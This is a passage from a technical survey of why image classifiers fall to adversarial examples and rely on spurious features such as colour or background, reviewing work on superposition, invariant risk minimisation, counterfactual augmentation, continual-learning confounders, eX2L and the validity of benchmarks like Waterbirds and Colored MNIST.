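More recent work looks for the cause in the way networks store information. A layer with 20 units has 20 dimensions, but it can represent more than 20 features if their directions are not all at right angles. This is called superposition. It works well when few features are active at once, but the features interfere with one another. If $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction, with length one, the network reads feature $j$ as

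$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The sum is usually small, but an attacker can increase it. If 100 other features each have an overlap $v_j\cdot v_i$ of 0.1 with feature $j$, raising each of them by 0.05 adds 0.5 to the reading of feature $j$ without changing that feature directly.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this with small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstructed them. They trained 30 networks on data of varying sparsity, from every feature being active in every example to each being active a tenth of the time. Networks trained on sparser data represented more features and made larger errors under attacks 10% as long as the average input. However, vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

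Sparser data also change the examples the attacker starts from, so the networks differed in more than superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that this second difference should have made the sparse networks more robust and so weakened the observed effect. In the reverse experiment, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and interference between features was about twice as high in ordinary networks as in robust ones.

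Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a large image network, so the ResNet-18 experiments used an indirect measure. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few active features. It reconstructed adversarially trained networks more accurately than ordinary ones, which suggests that the adversarially trained networks had less superposition. PGD attacks also raised the average number of active features in the final layer from 126 to 351. However, Ilyas and colleagues would also expect robust networks to contain fewer features, since adversarial training makes a network discard the fragile ones. The ResNet-18 results therefore don't show whether superposition causes the vulnerability or only accompanies it.

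*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) uses a task in which the true class is known after any attack. Each input has several numbers per class, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest sum. A linear network compresses the input into $m$ dimensions and then chooses among $k$ classes. The classes have to share dimensions when $m$ is smaller than $k$, but each can have its own when $m=k$. With $m=k$, the researchers found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts at any of the budgets they tried.

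They also calculated the best attack in advance from the network's weights. To move an input from class $s$ to class $t$, the ideal change is proportional to

$$W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s),$$

where $W_e$ is the matrix that compresses the input and $w_s$ and $w_t$ are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. The changes that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with this prediction for six classes in two dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random changes had a similarity of about zero.

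Correlations in the data affected how often attacks transferred between networks. When the inputs were independent, different networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs had a strong shared pattern of correlation, the networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. A correlation can therefore affect which attacks work even if the attacker does not exploit it as a cue for the class.

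The evidence from images is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the final classification. On CIFAR-10, they compared the predicted and actual effects of an attack on the classes it did not target. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. The two-dimensional version was also a poor classifier, with 58.7% accuracy on unaltered pictures compared with 89.3%. In networks without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

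Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. CToy would be useful for investigating other causes because it has few designed features. A ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions in its last layer before classification and only three classes to separate. If small attacks still worked on the colour-randomised version, crowding among the classes would be an unlikely explanation, although earlier layers could still store many features of edges and positions in superposition.

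### Training against attacks can increase reliance on spurious features

Moayeri and colleagues use a linear model to explain why adversarial training can make a network rely more on spurious features. They assume that the features $X$ have a joint normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and that

$$Y=\langle X,\theta_{\text{opt}}\rangle+W,$$

where $W$ is independent normal noise with variance $\sigma_w^2$. The true weights $\theta_{\text{opt}}$ are nonzero only for the core features, their term for the features that determine $Y$. The spurious features correlate with the core ones but add nothing once the core features are known. For an attacker with an $\ell_p$ budget of $\epsilon$, the average squared error of a model with weights $\theta$ is

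$$\left(1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}\right)\sigma_\theta^2+\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sigma_\theta+\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q\right)^2,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1,$$

where $\sigma_\theta^2=(\theta-\theta_{\text{opt}})^{\top}\Sigma(\theta-\theta_{\text{opt}})+\sigma_w^2$ is the error without an attack. Adversarial training therefore has to balance ordinary accuracy against a small $\lVert\theta\rVert_q$, which measures how far an attacker can move the prediction per unit of budget.

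In a simple example, one core feature has a true weight of 1, and a spurious feature is an exact copy of it. The model can use the core feature alone or give each feature a weight of 0.5, and both choices work equally well without an attack. The table shows $\lVert\theta\rVert_q$ for each choice.

| Attacker's budget limits | Core feature alone | Both features |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all changes ($\ell_1$) | 1 | 0.5 |
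| Length of the change ($\ell_2$) | 1 | 0.71 |
| Largest single change ($\ell_\infty$) | 1 | 1 |

Using both the original feature and its copy helps against $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks but not against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. But if the copy is three times as large as the original, a weight of one third on the copy alone gives the same prediction and cuts the attacker's influence to a third. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern when they solved the model numerically with two core and three spurious features. When they then disturbed the spurious correlations, models that used all the features did worse than models restricted to the core ones.

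The tests used twenty adversarially trained networks. ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s were each trained on ImageNet against $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ attacks, with five budgets for each type of attack. One test used ImageNet-9, which puts objects on new backgrounds taken either from the same class or from random classes. Nine of the ten $\ell_2$ networks, but only five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks, lost more accuracy from random backgrounds than the ordinary networks did. The relative loss was 18.9% for a ResNet-50 trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 5, compared with 9.7% after ordinary training. On Waterbirds, all ten $\ell_2$ networks and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks had a larger accuracy gap between usual and unusual backgrounds than their ordinary counterparts.

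Adversarially trained networks are also less accurate on ordinary pictures, which could have explained a larger drop in accuracy on other datasets. The researchers therefore divided each network's accuracy on altered or unusual pictures by its accuracy on ImageNet. This ratio was about the same for all the networks on pictures with added noise or blur, which leave the link between object and background intact. On ObjectNet, where that link is broken, the ratio was lower for adversarially trained networks. The results fit the linear model well for $\ell_2$ training but are mixed for $\ell_\infty$ training, the kind most often used in comparisons at 8/255.

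Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that their spurious features, mostly visible backgrounds, may differ from the imperceptible ones that other researchers blame for adversarial examples. Adversarial training could make a network ignore faint spurious patterns while relying more on backgrounds. Resistance to attacks is therefore poor evidence that a network is free of confounding. A network that classifies CToy pictures by the colour of large, bright blocks might withstand every attack at 8/255 and still fail once the colours no longer match the classes. The sphere networks had no confounded feature to learn, but attackers could still fool them easily. If a method is said to improve resistance to attacks and also reduce reliance on confounded features, each claim needs its own test, such as accuracy under attack for the first and accuracy on colour-randomised pictures for the second.

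### What each explanation predicts

The table gives predictions for small-budget attacks on CToy, on its colour-randomised version, and on a simpler set that has no blocks and whose shapes have a fixed size and position. "Other data" marks a prediction that one of the experiments above tested on a different dataset, and "open" marks one that none of them tested.

| Explanation | Colour follows class | Colour is random | Fewer features |
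|---|---|---|---|
| Confounding | Attacks work by changing colour. Partly tested: CToy, but only at 128/255 | Attacks fail. Other data: on tinted CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was lowest without a link | Attacks fail. Open |
| Useful but fragile features | Attacks work only if the pictures contain faint patterns that predict the class. Open | Same as with confounded colours, unless the faint patterns depend on colour. Open | Attacks fail if no faint patterns remain. Other data: filtering CIFAR-10 made attacks less successful |
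| Memorised label errors | Attacks fail, because CToy's labels are correct. Open | Attacks fail for the same reason. Open | Attacks fail unless someone adds label errors. Other data: they worked on plain squares with 10% wrong labels |
| High-dimensional geometry | Attacks work if the network makes some errors and the pictures vary in many directions. Open | Same as with confounded colours at an equal error rate. Other data: attacks worked on the spheres | Attacks become harder. Other data: on spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors |
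| Superposition | Attacks work if the network has to store features in shared dimensions. Open | About the same as with confounded colours. Other data: attacks worked in toy networks with independent inputs | Attacks fail if every feature has its own dimension. Other data: none of 1,000 attempts succeeded in a toy network |

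## Testing whether a training method learns shape instead of colour

Test pictures with reversed or random colours can show whether a training method has made a network use shape instead of colour. But a good score on one dataset doesn't show how much of the result came from the method and how much from the dataset, the tuning or extra information about colour. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a useful case because its critics examined it on the same coloured digits that Arjovsky and colleagues used to introduce it.

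### How invariant risk minimisation works

IRM needs training data from several environments in which colour predicts the label to different degrees. It divides the network into a representation $\Phi$, which turns a picture into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. The aim is to solve

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_{e}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

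The constraint requires one $w$ to be the best classifier for these features in each environment separately. With the usual losses, this means that examples with the same feature values have the same average label in every environment.

On Colored MNIST, colour fails the requirement that the best prediction from a feature be the same in every environment. If the two labels are written as −1 and 1, the best prediction from colour alone is ±0.6 in the environment where colour matches the label 80% of the time and ±0.8 in the one where it matches 90% of the time. The best prediction from the digit is ±0.5 in both environments.

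Solving the problem exactly would mean running one optimisation inside another, so Arjovsky and colleagues train a simpler version called IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\sum_{e}R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left\lVert\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\right\rVert^2.$$

Here $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself, and $w$ is a single number that multiplies it. The penalty is zero if scaling all predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the error in any environment. The developer chooses the penalty's weight, $\lambda$.

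Suppose a network predicts ±0.7 from colour, a compromise between the two environments. With half the squared error as the loss, its total loss across the two environments is 0.51, compared with 0.75 for a network that predicts ±0.5 from the digit. The colour network is therefore better under ordinary training (ERM). But its predictions are too weak in one environment and too strong in the other, which gives gradients of −0.07 and 0.07 and a total penalty of $0.0098\lambda$. The digit network has no penalty, so it has the lower IRMv1 objective once $\lambda$ exceeds about 24.

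### The original result

Arjovsky and colleagues trained each network ten times. The table gives mean accuracies in per cent, with standard deviations.

| Classifier | Training environments | Test environment, colours reversed |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale digits | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Ideal classifier that ignores colour | 75 | 75 |

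IRM came within about six points of a network trained without colour. Its two scores can also be used to roughly estimate what caused the remaining errors. Suppose the label the network infers from the digit is right with probability $d$, and the network predicts the label indicated by colour instead in a share $t$ of the cases where the two differ. Its accuracy is then $d+t(q-d)$, where $q$ is the probability that colour matches the label. Fitting the two scores, with $q$ set to 0.85 and 0.1, gives $t\approx5\%$ and $d\approx70\%$. By this estimate, IRM had nearly removed the reliance on colour, and most of the remaining loss in accuracy came from failures to recognise digits.

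However, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* points out that Arjovsky and colleagues set up the ERM networks arbitrarily but chose IRM's settings by keeping the network with the highest minimum accuracy across all three environments, including the test environment. The 66.9% therefore shows what IRM can achieve when somebody already knows how the colours will change.

### A solution that IRMv1 should reject

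*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* also found a fault in IRMv1 itself. The paper reduces Colored MNIST to two bits, one for whether the digit is in 0–4 or 5–9 and one for its colour, which makes it possible to calculate the optimal solutions exactly. In its main counterexample, the digit bit matches the label 90% of the time. The colour bit matches the label 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments, and 10% of the time at test.

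The next table shows how strongly each solution favours the digit's label, where 1 means certainty, and the resulting losses. "Strict IRMv1" is the limit as $\lambda$ goes to infinity.

| Solution | Prediction if colour agrees with digit | Prediction if colour disagrees | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
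| Strict IRMv1 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predict 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 |

Strict IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does, and its test loss is more than twice that of exact IRM. All three solutions still predict the label that the digit's shape indicates every time, so they have the same 90% accuracy. Colour changes only their confidence, so accuracy alone does not reveal the failure.

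IRMv1 checks only whether one common multiplier would improve the predictions. In the second training environment, the best predictions are 0.93 when colour agrees and 0.50 when it does not. Strict IRMv1 predicts 0.96, which is slightly too high, and 0.29, which is too low. Making every prediction larger would help one group of pictures and harm the other by the same amount, so the gradient is zero. Exact IRM would reject this solution because it compares the environments separately for each value of the features.

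Colored MNIST happens to avoid the problem. Let $a$ be the prediction when colour agrees with the digit, $b$ the prediction when it disagrees, and $\eta$ the share of labels that contradict the digit. With squared loss, the gradient is zero in every environment if $a=b$, or if

$$a+b=\frac{1}{1-2\eta}\quad\text{and}\quad a^2A+b^2(1-A)=a(q-\eta)+b(1-\eta-q),$$

where $A$ is the probability that digit and colour agree. The second pair of equations has real solutions only when $8\eta(1-\eta)\le1$, which means at most about 14.6% label noise. At the 25% of Colored MNIST, the misleading solutions do not exist. At the 10% of the counterexample they do, and adding training environments with similar colour probabilities does not remove them. The paper reports a similar failure for the logistic loss, with 5% label noise.

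Trained networks showed a milder form of the fault. The researchers trained networks with each method 100 times, using random settings, and measured the test loss. On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 did much better than ERM, even when settings were not chosen by test results. With the probabilities of the counterexample, the two methods performed about the same. IRMv1's disadvantage became clearer when the network processed the greyscale digit and the total colour separately, which is closer to the two bits.

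The experiments also showed that it is hard to choose a network without test data. On the original dataset, the IRMv1 network with the lowest training objective used a very large $\lambda$ and had a clearly higher test loss than a constant prediction of 0. A very large $\lambda$ is also risky because the frequencies in a sample never exactly match the intended probabilities. In a two-bit example with three environments and 25% label noise, the strict version found the invariant solution. Changing the noise to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with similarly small changes to colour, left the constant prediction of 0 as the only solution.

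Even exact IRM can select a poor feature when several have a stable relation to the label. Another example in the paper has two such features. A rule based on the first has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while the loss of a rule based on the second varies with how often that feature is uninformative. If the second feature is unusually informative in all the training environments, IRM selects it, although the first rule has the lower loss in the worst environment.

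### How many environments are enough?

Two environments are enough for exact IRM in the two-bit problem because colour is the only spurious feature. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses data with $d_e$ features whose relation to the label varies between environments. If the image is a linear function of its underlying features and the representation is also linear, IRM recovers the best invariant classifier under mild conditions when there are more than $d_e$ environments. When there are $d_e$ or fewer, and the average feature values are linearly independent across environments, some solution satisfies IRM's constraint but uses spurious features and has a lower training error than the invariant classifier.

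Suppose a dataset has two spurious features, patch colour and background brightness, each with variance 1 within a class. In the first environment, they average 1 and 2 for one class and −1 and −2 for the other. In the second, they average 2 and 1 for the first class and −2 and −1 for the other. Each feature's relation to the label changes between environments, but their sum averages 3 for the first class and −3 for the other in both, so the same classifier on the sum is best in both. IRM's invariance condition therefore doesn't rule out using the sum. In a new environment with the signs reversed, the sum predicts the wrong class. A third training environment with averages of 2 and 2 would reveal that the sum's relation to the label is not stable, because the sum would average 4 instead of 3.

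This result made precise a worry that Arjovsky and colleagues already had. Their guarantee for linear IRM needed many environments, and they called it pessimistic because fewer were enough in their experiments. In one set of regressions with ten spurious features and three environments, IRM's estimates were in most cases orders of magnitude more accurate than ERM's. Those environments differed only in the amount of random variation, whereas the proof by Rosenfeld and colleagues assumes that the features' average values point in different directions.

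Having several training environments is not enough if the relation between colour and label is the same in all of them. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* found that IRM did no better than ERM either with a 60:40 arrangement of colours or with four environments in which every label had a single colour.

For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a nearly perfect score on IRM's penalised objective does not guarantee invariance. They constructed a network that ignores the spurious features when their values are close to those of a training environment and behaves like ERM elsewhere. It departs from the invariant classifier on at most a share

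$$p_\epsilon=\exp\left(-\tfrac18\,d_e\min\{\epsilon-1,(\epsilon-1)^2\}\right)$$

of the training data, where $\epsilon>1$ determines how far the well-behaved regions extend. With 1,000 spurious features and $\epsilon=1.5$, that is about one picture in 37 trillion, so no realistic training set would reveal the difference. If the test features lie far from every training environment, the network follows the ERM rule almost everywhere. When their correlations have also reversed strongly enough, it can get about 97.5% of the pictures wrong.

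The proof shows that such a network exists and scores almost the same on the objective as an invariant one, but not that gradient descent would find it. Still, when a trained network passes the invariance test in its training environments, its behaviour under a large change of colour is unknown until it is tested.

### What happened under equal tuning

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training methods, including ERM and IRM, on seven datasets. The researchers tried 20 random choices of settings for each method and test environment. They repeated the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, training 45,900 networks in total. They concluded that carefully implemented ERM matched the state of the art across the datasets, which leaves no general advantage for IRM.

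They compared three ways of choosing a network. For Colored MNIST with the original reversed test environment, one can calculate which of two simple rules each would favour:

| How the developer chooses | Score of a colour rule | Score of a digit rule | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation pictures from the training environments | 85% | 75% | Colour |
| Train in one environment, validate in the other, and average | 85% | 75% | Colour |
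| Validation pictures from the test environment | 10% | 75% | Digit |

Only the last option favours models that rely on the digit's shape, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid benchmarking method because it requires access to the test environment. They include it for comparison and allow 20 evaluations per method. They consider an algorithm incomplete without a selection rule.

The study also averages over three test environments, which makes Colored MNIST look easier for ERM by hiding its large failure in the one difficult case. Each environment takes a turn as the test set. When the reversed environment is used for training, colour matches the label in only 45% or 50% of the pooled training pictures, so the best ERM rule follows the digit. An ideal ERM classifier would score 75% in each of those two cases and 10% when tested on the reversed environment, for an average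 of 53%.

On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, their ERM averaged 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier result they cite. They used a ResNet-50, while most earlier work on PACS used a ResNet-18, so the result is partly evidence for better networks as well as for ERM. The comparison shows how strong ordinary training can be, but not whether IRM's penalty helps when colour predicts a noisy label better than shape does.

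Only part of the original claim has held up. On Colored MNIST, IRMv1 can make a network rely far less on colour, and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* found a large advantage over ERM without test-set selection. But a developer cannot supply any few environments and count on getting a classifier that keeps working when correlations change. Whether the classifier keeps working depends on how many spurious features there are, how they vary, how noisy the labels are and how the developer chooses $\lambda$.

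### Making the missing pictures

A developer who knows that colour is the problem can attack it more directly by making pictures with new combinations of colour and shape. The counterfactual generative network of Sauer and Geiger learns three mechanisms from labelled images. One produces a mask $m$ that marks the object's shape, one a texture $f$ and one a background $b$. A fixed formula then combines them:

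$$x=m\odot f+(1-m)\odot b,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the pictures pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 1, the result shows the texture, and where it is 0, the background.

The design limits the information each mechanism can pass on. Training pushes the mask's values towards 0 or 1, so the mask can carry little information about colour. For handwritten digits, the texture mechanism cuts its output into patches and rearranges them, which destroys the digit's outline. The digit version also replaces the background mechanism with a second texture mechanism, because these images don't need a coherent background.

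The program makes new training pictures by choosing a separate random class for each mechanism. It might combine the shape of an ostrich with the texture of a strawberry and an underwater background. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so there are a billion combinations. A classifier that has to predict the shape's class cannot use the texture or background, because both are random. Sauer and Geiger train an ensemble with a shared body and separate outputs for shape, texture and background.

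Tests of the method used digits with one informative colour, digits with informative foreground and background colours, and digits with animal textures. In training, the spurious signal matched the label at least 90% of the time. Adding counterfactual digits consistently improved results on the test pictures, and adding more always helped.

The ImageNet version needed more help from pretrained networks. It started from the image generator BigGAN and used a second network to separate objects from backgrounds. Sauer and Geiger found that training on counterfactual images improved robustness outside the training distribution but slightly reduced ordinary accuracy. Equal numbers of real and counterfactual images worked best. A smaller share of counterfactuals gave worse results, and a larger share lengthened training without improving results.

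The numbers of Colored MNIST show why the share matters. A perfect generator would make colour match the label in half of the new pictures and leave the digit's reliability at 75%. With $r$ new pictures for every original, colour would match the label with probability

$$\frac{0.85+0.5r}{1+r}.$$

This falls below 75% once $r$ exceeds 0.4, and the best rule then follows the digit whenever digit and colour conflict. With fewer new pictures, even an ideal learner would keep following colour.

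In these experiments, the developer supplies the information that shape matters by training the classifier to predict the class given to the shape mechanism, so they do not test whether a learner can discover this itself.

### Which part of the picture should change?

Reddy and colleagues asked whether all three mechanisms are necessary, and whether any augmentation that mixes images would be enough. They used digits with coloured foregrounds and backgrounds, where a 1, for example, is usually white on green.

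CutMix, which pastes a patch from one image into another, leaves shape and colour confounded, because a patch from an image of a white 1 on a green background still shows part of the 1 in those colours. If CutMix is treated as an intervention on the whole image, it also removes the arrow from shape to image in the causal graph, which makes shape, the causal feature, harder to learn. Rotating or resizing a digit does not help either, because its colours stay the same.

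If the program instead keeps a picture's colours and replaces its digit with a randomly chosen one, this single change removes the link between the digit and both the foreground and background colours. Randomising only the foreground colour would leave the background as a shortcut. Reddy and colleagues therefore argue that a developer does not have to learn or change every factor the way counterfactual generative networks do. They tested their simpler procedure on three datasets of digits and on CelebA, and report that it helped existing methods perform well, although they did not aim to beat the best published scores.

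Adding new pictures to the old ones reduces the confounding but does not remove it. In the triangle example, colour matches shape 80% of the time. Adding an equal number of pictures with independent shapes and colours lowers this to 57% in the combined set, and lowers the confounding measure of Reddy and colleagues from 1.33 bits to about 0.33. Training on the new pictures alone would bring the measure to zero, but only if the generator made no mistakes.

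### When the confounder changes from task to task

IRM and augmentation both assume that the developer can train on all the data together. *Where is the Truth?* (Busch, Kamath et al., 2024) studies what happens when data arrive in stages, each with its own confounded feature. It derives the consequences in logic, then tests them on ConCon, a dataset rendered for that purpose.

Let $g$ be the true rule and $c_t$ the property that accompanies it in task $t$. In the "strict" version, every positive picture of task $t$ satisfies both $g$ and $c_t$, and every negative picture satisfies neither. A network can therefore solve each task with either rule. A rule $r$ that solves all three tasks together has to satisfy

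$$g\wedge(c_1\vee c_2\vee c_3)\;\Rightarrow\;r\;\Rightarrow\;g\vee(c_1\wedge c_2\wedge c_3),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or", and the arrows mean "implies". No single confounder passes this test. In ConCon, $g$ is "the picture contains a sphere and a small cube", and the three confounders are the presence of a blue, a metal and a large object. "Contains a blue object" solves the first task but fails in the second, where blue objects can appear in positive and negative pictures alike.

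The "disjoint" version removes this protection. Each confounder appears only in the positive pictures of its own task, so a model can solve all three tasks with the rule "contains a blue, metal or large object" and ignore spheres and cubes. Joint training therefore helps against changing confounders only if pictures from one task contradict the shortcuts of another.

Each ConCon picture shows four objects, and each object has one of two sizes, two materials, three shapes and eight colours. Busch and colleagues generated 3,000 training, 750 validation and 750 test pictures for both the positive and the negative sets. They also made an unconfounded set in which only the true rule determines the label.

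The results matched the predictions. On the strict version, a network trained on all tasks together could learn the true rule, while networks trained on one task after another relied on the confounders. Standard methods for preventing a network from forgetting earlier tasks did not solve the problem, which makes sense because remembering an earlier task doesn't help if the network learned the wrong rule from it, such as "blue means positive".

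The network could fail to learn the true rule even when the experimenters kept all the earlier pictures and added each new task to them. By the last stage, it had the same data as in joint training, so the difference in results must come from what it had learned in earlier stages.

Even with joint training, a network could learn a wrong rule. No task includes a picture with a sphere and a small cube but no blue, metal or large object, although such pictures can exist. The rule "sphere and small cube, plus at least one confounder" therefore also solves every strict task. Busch and colleagues expect a network to learn the true rule instead because it is simpler. This is an assumption about how networks learn, and their experiments support it for this dataset.

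### eX2L and the missing control

In May 2026, Medina and colleagues proposed a method for developers who have a label for the confounded feature in every training picture. Their eX2L trains one network to predict the class and another to predict the confounded feature. For each picture, it computes a map of the regions that influence each prediction, using an attribution method called Grad-CAM, and penalises similarity between the maps:

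$$\ell_{\text{class}}+\lambda_c\,\ell_{\text{confounder}}+\lambda_{\text{sim}}\,S(M_{\text{class}},M_{\text{confounder}}).$$

Here $M$ stands for the maps and $S$ measures their similarity. This suits pictures in which an animal and its background occupy different regions. It is less clear why it should work on Colored MNIST, where the digit itself is coloured. Medina and colleagues report that the class network concentrates on the digit's edges.

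They compared five versions of eX2L with seven other methods, using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and three runs each. The table gives the average and then the worst-group accuracy of selected methods, in per cent. DANN trains features that a second network cannot use to identify the environment. The eX2L version shown compares the maps by mean absolute error (MAE).

| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | Spawrious, one-to-one, easy | Spawrious, many-to-many, hard |
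|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 32.96 / 25.11 | 62.86 / 23.68 | 91.00 / 84.12 | 77.37 / 54.91 |
| IRM | 65.11 / 64.59 | 89.16 / 84.42 | 93.01 / 86.20 | 64.66 / 35.19 |
| DANN | 67.32 / 66.42 | 90.71 / 85.41 | 94.04 / 87.55 | 76.75 / 55.41 |
| Group DRO | 66.14 / 63.79 | 90.50 / 85.95 | 95.13 / 90.32 | 77.70 / 54.40 |
| eX2L (MAE) | 69.02 / 67.63 | 89.59 / 87.45 | 94.30 / 88.05 | 82.24 / 66.31 |

The task on CelebA is to recognise hair colour, which is confounded with gender. Another version of eX2L reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.07% on this task, the same as Group DRO.

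IRM's results are consistent with its earlier ones. It did far better than ERM on Colored MNIST, where colour's reliability differs between the training environments, but much worse on the hard Spawrious split. In that split's training data, the background always identifies the pair of breeds, so a rule that uses background looks invariant. The stopping rule probably also helped IRM on Colored MNIST. Medina and colleagues decided when to stop training using the mean of average and worst-group accuracy on validation data, which penalises a network that relies on colour.

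eX2L's largest gain is on the hard Spawrious split, where its worst-group accuracy was 10.9 points higher than DANN's. The standard deviations were 8.7 and 9.3 points, so three runs cannot establish a difference of this size with confidence. The choice of similarity measure mattered even more. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 38.02% to 66.31% across the five versions, and the lowest-scoring version did worse than ERM.

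It is unclear how much eX2L's penalty contributes, because Medina and colleagues drew its training pictures equally from every combination of class and confounded feature but drew ERM's at random. In Colored MNIST, equal sampling makes each colour equally common for both labels, while the digit still predicts the label 75% of the time. Ordinary training on those pictures should favour the digit even without the penalty's comparison of maps.

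Preliminary tests of eX2L tried eleven similarity measures with both random and equal sampling. On Colored MNIST, worst-group validation accuracy was between 0% and 22.42% with random sampling, and between 55.15% and 67.83% with equal sampling, so the penalty alone did not stop the network from relying on colour. eX2L (MAE) beat Group DRO, which also used equal sampling, by 3.8 points in worst-group accuracy on Colored MNIST and 1.5 on Waterbirds. Measuring what the maps add would require training ERM with equal sampling and the same tuning, but the main results don't include that comparison.

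## Whether results on synthetic images hold for photographs

A training method that makes a network ignore the colour of digits may not help a network that classifies birds, faces or tissue samples. Photographs differ from generated shapes in several ways, and any of these differences can make a conclusion that holds on CToy fail on photographs.

In CToy, block colour is the only confounded feature, so randomising it removes the confounding. A photograph contains many confounded features, and nobody has a list of them. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, trained a classifier to tell freight cars from passenger cars on ordinary ImageNet photographs, then searched for image features that changed its prediction. They found graffiti, which earlier researchers had reported, and a view down a receding railway track,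 which was new. A developer who knew only about the graffiti would have corrected for it but not for the track.

Other features are partly causal. Ripening turns a tomato red, so colour is good evidence of ripeness, but a red lamp over a market stall also makes tomatoes look red, and some varieties are green when ripe. A good classifier should make some use of colour, so a flip rate of zero would be a fault. If an experimenter recolours a ripe tomato green, it is unclear whether the correct label changes. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an umbrella, which usually suggests rain but misleads a model when somebody carries one in sunshine.

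In some datasets of real images, certain combinations of label and confounder never occur. Camelyon17 consists of microscope images of tissue, with or without tumours, from several hospitals. Bender and colleagues selected training images from it in which the hospital always predicted the tumour label. A researcher using generated shapes could add the missing combination by changing one line of code, but here someone would have to obtain healthy tissue from a hospital that had contributed only tumours.

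Labels can also be wrong, and this affects which networks do well. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained networks on Colored MNIST with different amounts of label noise and tested them on correctly labelled digits with a weaker link to colour. With little noise, the networks that were more accurate on the training distribution were also more accurate on the test digits, but with more noise they were less accurate on those digits. The same reversal appeared on satellite images with noisy labels, but not when training stopped before the networks had fitted those labels.

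Finally, most work on photographs starts from a network pretrained on other data. The experimenter did not choose the correlations in that data and does not know everything in it. By the time a network pretrained on ImageNet is trained on Waterbirds, it has probably already processed many pictures of birds in their usual habitats. Pretraining may also help, because the network already has features for recognising a bird.

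### Methods rank differently on different benchmarks

Waterbirds is partly synthetic, since its images are made by pasting photographed birds onto photographed backgrounds. The classifier has to predict whether the bird lives on land or on water, and experimenters set how often the background matches the type of bird. They therefore know which feature is confounded with the label and how strongly, as they would with fully synthetic images.

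A method that does well on Waterbirds may not have a general ability to resist spurious correlations. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun compared published worst-group accuracies for 22 training methods. Results on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with those on CelebA, and negatively correlated with those on NICO++, a set of photographs of animals, plants and objects in contexts such as grass or water. DFR, which retrains only the last layer of a network, was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++. Saturation does not explain the disagreement, because scores varied about equally on Waterbirds and NICO++, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points.

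Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a useful benchmark:

- Ordinary training must fail on some groups. They measure this by how much the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network varies between groups.
- The benchmark must separate methods. They measure this by how much worst-group accuracy varies between methods.
- Methods should rank similarly on benchmarks that pose similar problems, and less similarly on benchmarks that pose different ones.

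ImageNetBG, a set of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes, met none of these. An ordinary network's accuracy varied between groups by only 0.65 points, compared with 12.65 on Waterbirds and 35.68 on Colored MNIST. The tested version has no background labels, so its groups are its classes, and the result is weak evidence about whether the network relies on backgrounds.

### Measuring how much the correlation matters

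The third requirement needs a measure of similarity. How often background and label go together is not enough, because a network cannot exploit a correlation it cannot see. A greyscale network on Colored MNIST is one example. Bell and colleagues therefore use a statistic that also depends on how easily a network learns each feature:

$$K=\log\frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}},M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}},M_{\text{ERM}})}.$$

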